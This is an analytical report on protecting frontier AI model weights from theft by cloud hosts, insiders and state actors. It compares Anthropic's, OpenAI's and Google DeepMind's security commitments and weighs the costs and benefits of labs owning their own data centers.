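This exchange revealed a third reading. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights, while the policy referred to people with access to the systems that process them. He asked around at Anthropic but couldn't find out why the policy used that wording.

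| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Is a host's technician covered by the promise? | Is a host's executive covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone with access to machines that process the weights (literal wording) | No | No, if the executive can get to the machines |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Yes, unless authorized | Only if not authorized |

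Under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic still had to protect the weights from an Amazon technician who can open the server but isn't authorized to read them. His impression was that it could, although he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought his original complaint applied again under this reading, since most data center executives presumably aren't authorized either.

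Anthropic's changelog supports Habryka's reading of "insider", because "relatively small number of employees" would be an odd way to describe the staff of three cloud companies. Karnofsky's argument about risk was stronger. Given what models could do at the time, he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups, and a theft by Google would not give them the model. Habryka accepted that this was a reasonable choice but wanted Anthropic to state it, by naming large compute providers as an exception or at least defining "insider".

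### Would a host try it?

Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and a 6 percent chance that one of them would decide within a year that it was worth the risk. A critic on Twitter thought 6 percent was far too high, arguing that the theft would be a felony, executives would go to prison, and Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers committed fraud over diesel emissions even though, in his view, they had less to gain.

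He also sketched a calculation. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The theft would then be worth about 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it would pay off on average unless discovery cost the company more than 30 percent of its value.

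The calculation assumes the company bears the risk. But shareholders would collect most of the gain, while the executive who gave the order would go to prison, so the executive would need a much better bet than the company would. Managers sometimes accept a bad bet anyway, as Volkswagen's did when they hid a fault in their own product. That case is weaker evidence about theft from a customer, because Microsoft's managers would have to send people to attack a partner.

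Another objection was that Habryka hadn't shown Anthropic's existing controls to be inadequate. In an earlier discussion, a commenter pointed out that cloud customers rarely get a system that doesn't require trusting the provider, so they compensate with other controls. He believed that Claude's weights ran inside TEEs, with keys released only as needed, in buildings already designed to limit what a dishonest employee can do. The same providers host the US government's Top Secret data.

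Habryka replied that the weights were in ordinary regions rather than the Top Secret ones. He also cited Anthropic's 2025 design paper with Pattern Labs, which called for protections that most data centers lacked. He offered to bet at two-to-one odds that an independent expert would side with him.

The commenter was right that Habryka was inferring a weakness from public evidence, without knowing what Anthropic had arranged. The inference is fairly strong when the threat is an executive, who can order changes to software, logs and physical access. It is weaker when the threat is a technician acting alone, because cloud companies build systems such as Nitro to guard against individual employees.

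### What version 3 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24. Anthropic has amended it four times since. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It argues that if one lab paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
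|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Guard against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Finish ambitious security research projects; log and analyze all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4 |

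SL4 appears only in the last column, and SL5 does not appear. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It would delay a highly capable model to meet them if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or if every competitor with one had strong safety measures.

Anthropic dropped its lists of the attackers it would and wouldn't withstand, so it no longer matters who counts as an "insider". It also dropped the line about partners' environments. Its policy has no rule for the companies that run the machines it uses. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. Without a rule for hosts, the officer has little to check a hosting contract against.

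One of the industry recommendations could affect hosts more. Anthropic says a lab should prepare for the strongest attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", and that members need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If a future regime bound Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Anthropic could stop treating them as threats. The regime would protect less against a technician recruited by a foreign state.

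These promises also depend on Anthropic noticing when a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an August report in which Anthropic discussed an unreleased model. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities.

### How critics and defenders read the change

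*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, noted that Anthropic had turned SL4 into a recommendation and dropped its commitment to pause, but had not weakened any protection already in place. So a host's customers are no worse off today, but they have lost a promise about future models.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, but also decides what counts as one. He concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about when to release a model.

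Habryka had predicted the retreat, telling Anthropic employees for years that no company could withstand state hackers without drastic measures and that Anthropic would relax its policy before it had to comply. He thinks the old promise did harm because it reassured people who worried about China stealing a powerful model.

Karnofsky, who defended the rewrite, conceded part of this. He said he now had a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. He also credited the old policy with pushing Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which the company might not have done otherwise.

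Defenders can reasonably say that an honest plan is better than a promise the company was going to break. But outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic of violating its policy at a host, as Habryka did, because the policy contains no specific commitment to violate.

### What Anthropic has done since

Version 3 moved most of the detail into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. In the October 19 update, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms its software runs on. Anthropic said it added them because it has a growing number of its own data centers and "bare-metal" deployments. The goals are part of a program of security improvements, a "strong majority" of which Anthropic aims to complete by July 1, 2027. Anthropic also thinks its models could automate AI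 research as soon as early 2027, so they could reach the threshold for which it recommends SL4 before the July target.

Anthropic has also experimented with stricter designs. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April it instead chose two other projects, one of which was a small prototype of its main work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built the prototype and planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It admitted that it had not focused on physical security to match, which matters most when someone else owns the building.

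The other project checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It would help detect a host or intruder who had swapped or altered the model, but it can't detect a thief who copies the weights without changing them.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), counts controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic may remove details from the public versions to honor contracts with third parties, but it must disclose that it has done so. A host's confidentiality terms could therefore keep its security arrangements hidden from the public. An outside reviewer sees nearly everything, but Anthropic's policy requires a review only in two cases: either the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version is heavily redacted, or the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

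In 2026, people at partner companies misused access to Anthropic's models without being authorized to touch the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used it for work outside their assignments, including with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so its own monitoring evidently didn't catch the contractors first. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. These firms don't host models, so the case is only indirect evidence about hosts.

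### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls such as layered defenses, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI didn't tie these controls to RAND's security levels, and it doesn't seem to have set a separate standard for outside data centers. At Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

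The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later, so it presumably considered its security sufficient by then. Since OpenAI rents its computers, those controls protect the weights only if they also hold at Microsoft, Oracle and its other hosts. OpenAI says it aims to keep weights encrypted until they reach verified GPUs, which would help protect them at these hosts, at least against staff who can't attack the hardware.

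Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security around SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it pointed out that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't adopt them.

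| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Highest RAND level mentioned | SL4, as an industry recommendation | None | SL4, as a recommendation |
| Separate security standard for outside hosts | None | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Who runs most of its machines | Other companies | Other companies | Google |

The missing standard matters least for Google DeepMind, whose parent company employs the technicians, designs the TPUs and writes the policy. Google's executives already decide what happens to Gemini's weights, so they would have no reason to steal them. A spy among the technicians would be just as dangerous at Google as elsewhere, but Google can investigate and dismiss its own employees, while Anthropic would have to ask Google to do it.

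### What level have the labs reached?

Labs don't publish a RAND security level for themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-placed person to have done so publicly is Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 Standard and deals with the companies' security staff. In her talk *Security*, on May 30, 2025, she judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, some labs were much lower, and none was on track to have SL5 available. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had confirmed it.

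Her estimate is now well over a year old, and labs have had time and money to improve. Anthropic has since delayed training its next base model to strengthen its defenses against theft. But it still can't promise to meet its own SL4 recommendation, and its October 2026 goals show that it still considers the physical security of its data centers unfinished.

Thiergart also rated the labs without separating them from their hosts. SL3 covers suppliers too, so a lab that meets it in its own offices still falls short at any host that doesn't. Habryka suspected that Microsoft was the weak host for Claude. He guessed that many attackers without a state's capabilities could steal the weights there, because he understood its data center security to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's. He was "really not confident" of this, and he cited Microsoft's reputation, not evidence about the machines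 that run Claude.

Thiergart thought that companies could reach up to SL4 without coordinating, but that SL5 would require the labs, the large cloud companies and the US government to work together. If she is right, a lab that rents its machines can't reach SL5 through its own policy, however strict. Its hosts would also have to make commitments and let someone check them.

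## Would labs be safer on sites they own?

A lab that ran its own data centers could set the security rules without a host's agreement. Control of a site matters more than legal title, so the argument for ownership is an argument for having the lab's own employees control the doors, the servers and the control plane.

### The case for ownership

The argument has five premises:

1. Everyone who can reach the weights takes orders from one company.
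2. That company can vet all of them by the same standard.
3. It can design protection into the site from the ground up.
4. It shares no control plane with strangers.
5. It can accept slower operations in return for better security.

Anthropic might need three other companies to agree before it could change a lock at the Texas site that Hut 8 is building, where Nvidia holds the lease and Lambda supplies the computing. If Anthropic owned the site, it could order the change itself. Ownership also affects who receives a government's demands for data. A court can order a host to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. If the lab runs the site, the government has to serve the order on the lab, which can contest it.

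But when one company runs the whole site, the lab's own insiders have more access. In colocation, one company has access to the hardware and another controls the software, which makes an attack like DDRop harder. A lab that owns its site has both, so it needs its own rules to keep the two jobs separate.

An owner could screen its technicians as strictly as its researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term operating jobs at a planned campus in Ohio. Screening that many people every 13 to 18 months, the interval the SL5 Standard proposes, means screening seven to nine each working day, which a large lab could manage. Screening builders would be harder. OpenAI expects 35,000 temporary construction jobs at the same campus over six years, and no company is likely to vet all of those workers as strictly as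 the people who protect its weights.

A lab can shape a site's design without owning it. At the campus in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI controls the chip grouping, cooling, racks and power supply, according to Tom's Hardware. It could therefore ask for shielded racks and filtered power. Its control doesn't obviously extend to the walls or the guards, and SB Energy will operate the campus. Owners don't always build from scratch. SpaceXAI put its first Colossus in a disused factory. Google bought a site near Cheyenne, Wyoming, in November 2026 after the developer Crusoe had worked on the location, approvals and power, according to RedState's *Anthropic Wants the Generators. Google Is Putting $17 Billion Into Wyoming* (2026).

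Labs that own their sites can also share them with outside customers, as SpaceXAI and Google do when they rent computing to Anthropic. Either company could give its own models a separate control plane, but owning the site doesn't mean it will.

Cloud companies sell reliability, so they have to repair machines at any hour. A lab that owned its site could work more slowly and leave broken servers for a supervised weekly visit. So far, though, labs are hurrying. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reported that Anthropic was pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leases, because every server it plugs in sooner could be very profitable.

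### The case against

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bigger security teams than any AI startup and have fought state hackers for longer. In late 2009, Google found that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen some of its intellectual property, and it rebuilt much of its security afterwards. Google and Amazon also design their own servers, which let them develop Google's Titan chips and Amazon's Nitro. A lab that buys standard servers has to rely on the management controllers that come with them.

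Large providers also sometimes hear about hardware flaws before the public does. Some were preparing fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, before researchers publicly disclosed the flaws in January 2018. A lab with its own data centers would need its suppliers to warn it just as early.

These companies have been hacked despite their experience. Besides the Storm-0558 break-in, Russian intelligence hackers spent weeks in late 2023 and early 2024 reading the email of senior Microsoft executives. A lab can also hire experienced people. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* (2026) named two managers with long experience at Google and a third from the data center company Stack Infrastructure. But they build data centers, and a lab would also need people with years of experience catching spies.

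New sites depend on builders in a hurry. At River Bend, a 245-megawatt site in Louisiana that Hut 8 is building for Anthropic, about 1,300 people work around the clock on land that was used for timber and hunting a year earlier, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Hut 8's chief executive said that building bitcoin mines had taught the company which parts of a conventional data center are overdesigned. A builder with that attitude would probably also resist a continuous radio shield, though he may have meant only backup power or cooling. An owner can write stricter terms into the contract but still has to inspect the work.

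SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarized ten risks listed by the security company Lava Labs. Owning the site removes at most two of them: weak separation between customers, if the lab doesn't share the site, and providers that aren't open about their security. Tampered firmware and compromised suppliers remain. Several others, including insecure management networks and building control systems, become the lab's responsibility. Lava Labs ranks the firmware, supply chain and management network risks among the five most severe, partly because they operate below the operating system and are hard to detect.

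Whether a lab would be safer on its own site depends on the attacker. A cloud provider is probably better at keeping out remote hackers, at least until the lab builds a comparable security team. The lab's own site protects better against the provider's staff, executives and legal obligations. An OC5 state could attack remotely or through the provider.

### Which layers change

The table shows who controls each layer under three arrangements. It includes only the layers that change hands when a lab leaves the cloud.

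| Layer | Cloud | Lab's own servers in a leased building | Site the lab owns and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Provider | Lab | Lab |
| Virtualization | Provider, unless the processor encrypts memory against it | Lab | Lab |
| Network fabric | Provider, unless the hardware encrypts every link | Lab | Lab |
| Scheduler and identity system | Provider | Lab | Lab |
| Server repairs | Provider | Lab | Lab |
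| Power and cooling | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Lab |
| Doors, guards and walls | Provider or its landlord | Landlord, except around the lab's locked area | Lab |

The lab takes over five of the seven layers when it puts its own servers in someone else's building. Buying the building changes only the last two. A lab that owns its site still depends on the chip maker, though a dishonest chip maker would find it harder to exploit a hidden flaw at a site it can't enter.

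"Lab" in the table means the lab's employees, who can also betray it. A lab that takes over a layer replaces another company's insiders with its own, whom it can choose, watch and dismiss.

### Lab-owned servers in a leased building

In this middle option, the lab buys or leases the servers, and its own staff install and repair them. The provider has no control plane there, so its administrators can't grant themselves access to the weights. There is also no provider hypervisor that could be secretly updated, and a government can't order a cloud company to extract data from servers the company doesn't run.

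The landlord could still help a thief. Leases commonly let a landlord enter in an emergency, and a thief could arrange an emergency. The builder may have hidden a device in a wall before the lab moved in. The landlord also runs the electricity supply, and spies can measure power use for clues about the computation. A lab can reduce these risks with its own guards and alarms, an inspection before it moves in, and a lease that requires a lab employee to accompany anyone who enters.

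A lab could also take over the power equipment. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators. A banker quoted by RedState said AI companies want to own such equipment to protect themselves from disruptions. If Anthropic's own staff ran the generators, fewer outsiders could measure the power supply, although nobody has suggested this was the reason for the deal.

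Staffing is probably the largest obstacle. OpenAI's estimate for Ohio works out to about 310 to 590 operating jobs per gigawatt, depending on whether it covers the full campus or only the first stage. Anthropic has agreed to lease chips that will draw about 4.5 gigawatts. At that rate, running the sites that house them would take roughly 1,400 to 2,600 people. Not all of these people would open servers, but the lab would have to recruit and vet most of them within a few years.

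### How much the labs own

| Lab | Site | Size and status in late 2026 | Announced money | Owner of the building | Who runs the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Near Cheyenne, Wyoming | Planned | $17 billion | Google | Google |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW, running | – | Meta | Meta |
| Meta | Louisiana | 5 GW project | – | Mostly outside investors | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW, running | – | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
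| Anthropic | River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW, due in 2027 | $3.25 billion bond for construction | Hut 8 | Outside partners |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York | Due to open during 2026 | $50 billion, including later sites | Not announced | Outside partners |
| Anthropic | Theseus sites, mainly in the US | No sites or dates announced | – | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Theseus |
| OpenAI | Milam County, Texas | 1 GW planned | $1 billion invested in SB Energy | SB Energy | SB Energy |
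| OpenAI | Ohio | 4.25 GW planned, possibly 8 GW | $105 billion financing commitment from Nvidia | SB Energy | Not announced |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI come closest to owning the sites they use, but even the richest of them also lease. Dina reported that Meta had moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet, and that Google had guaranteed $44 billion of rent on buildings it does not own. At Meta's Louisiana campus, funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake in 2025, while Meta agreed to oversee construction and manage the property.

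Anthropic speaks of its own data centers, but it rents nearly every part of them. Its plan with Fluidstack, announced in November 2025, was the first major construction project it took on directly instead of through cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Investors valued Fluidstack, a young company, at $7.5 billion in July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). Anthropic expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs, but it did not say in its announcement who would employ the people who run the machines.

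These sites now belong to a program called Anthropic Direct, which puts chips that Anthropic controls in buildings made to its specifications. A single site can involve many companies. At River Bend, Hut 8 borrowed the money and is constructing the building, and Google guarantees the lease. The chips are TPUs, which Google develops with Broadcom. An investment vehicle led by Apollo, with Broadcom's backing, is buying them and leasing them to Anthropic, which can buy them for a nominal price after five years.

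Accounts differ on who will operate Anthropic's data centers. In June 2026, San Diego Sun relayed a report that Anthropic planned to operate leased data centers itself. But *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News), relaying *Fortune*'s account of Anthropic's prospectus, said that outside partners would supply the real estate, the power and "data center operations". Macquarie (2026) announced that Theseus, the company it set up with GIC, would develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic.

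"Operations" might cover only power, cooling and guards. Anthropic would then be taking the middle course, with its own staff handling the servers. If it also covers server repair, partner technicians would have the same access as a cloud provider's technicians. Anthropic's new security goals for its physical sites suggest that it recognizes the problem, but it's still unclear who would open the servers.

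Either way, Google helps design the chips at River Bend but another company controls the building, whereas in its own cloud Google does both. Google could sign a false attestation report, but its people would also need access to the site to steal the weights. Anthropic would still depend on Google to find and fix flaws in the TPUs.

OpenAI, which couldn't borrow cheaply enough to build its own sites, will lease the Ohio campus for 20 years. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the deal as completing the company's pivot from building to renting. As of early 2026, OpenAI owned no data centers, according to Tom's Hardware, though it controlled the design of the campuses it used.

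### What direct control costs

Money may not be the main obstacle. Leasing chips directly will cost Anthropic about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, excluding the building, according to a *Financial Times* estimate relayed by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) reported a 15-year lease worth $19.6 billion for the Texas site, which is expected to have about 350 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt of similar space would cost about $3.7 billion a year. Electricity at six cents a kilowatt-hour would add about half a billion. The total would be a little over $11 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion for a gigawatt of SpaceX's cloud, which includes the building and power.

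The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and Anthropic paid SpaceX for capacity it could use soon. But it suggests that a lab could put billions into guards, shielding and technicians at sites it controls and still spend less than it pays its most expensive host. Anthropic says the program is meant to cut costs and reduce its dependence on competitors, so it may not use the savings for security.

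Getting direct control of a site takes longer than using someone else's. Crews began leveling the ground at River Bend in February 2026, and the site won't open until 2027. Power equipment can take years to arrive, so Anthropic bought another company's place in the queue for generators. A lab also may not be able to build where it wants, because voters in the November 2026 midterm elections backed candidates and measures that would stop data center construction in some places.

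Delay is expensive for a company with more demand than computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. At $11 billion a year per gigawatt, a 245-megawatt site costs about $2.7 billion a year and, at that ratio, would support about $5.6 billion in revenue. Opening three months late to install shielding would therefore cost about $1.4 billion in sales, if the new machines earned as much as the company's average. A loss that large would tempt executives to open without the shielding.

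Anthropic's contracts with its hosts also require it to pay Google at least $111.1 billion by July 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by April 2036, however much computing it uses, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA. It could use their machines for older models and less sensitive research, but it would be tempted to run its best model there.

### A small site for the most sensitive models

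A lab could avoid much of this expense by owning one small site and keeping its most sensitive models there. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, a site drawing 10 megawatts would have the equivalent of about 7,900 Nvidia H100 chips. If each copy of the model took the equivalent of 16 H100s and handled 32 requests at once, the site could handle about 15,700 simultaneous requests. That would be enough for every researcher at a frontier lab, but not for the much larger number of AI agents that a lab might want to use for its own research.

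At the rate above, the site would cost about $110 million a year. Even if shielding and guards tripled the cost, it would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at the current rate, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A small site is also easier to staff. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two guards, two technicians and two system operators on duty at all times would therefore take about 30. A lab could interview all of them, clear them to its highest level and pay them well enough to discourage bribery. It could also put its key service and encrypted backups in the same building, separated so that no one person could reach both.

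A 10-megawatt site can't train a frontier model, though, so the weights have to be produced elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model spends four months on a provider-run training campus with a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, then eight months at the small site with a 0.5 percent yearly risk. The training period adds about 0.67 percentage points of risk and the small site about 0.33, for a total of 1 percent. That is half the 2 percent risk of staying on the campus all year, but two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from training.

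The benefit also ends when the lab sells the model through its usual hosts, so a small site is most useful for models the lab never releases.

To reduce the risk during training, the lab would need the same control over a much larger site. River Bend's 245 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 190,000 H100 chips at New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips, which might be enough for a large training run. Anthropic would have to keep customer traffic off the site and have its own technicians repair the servers.
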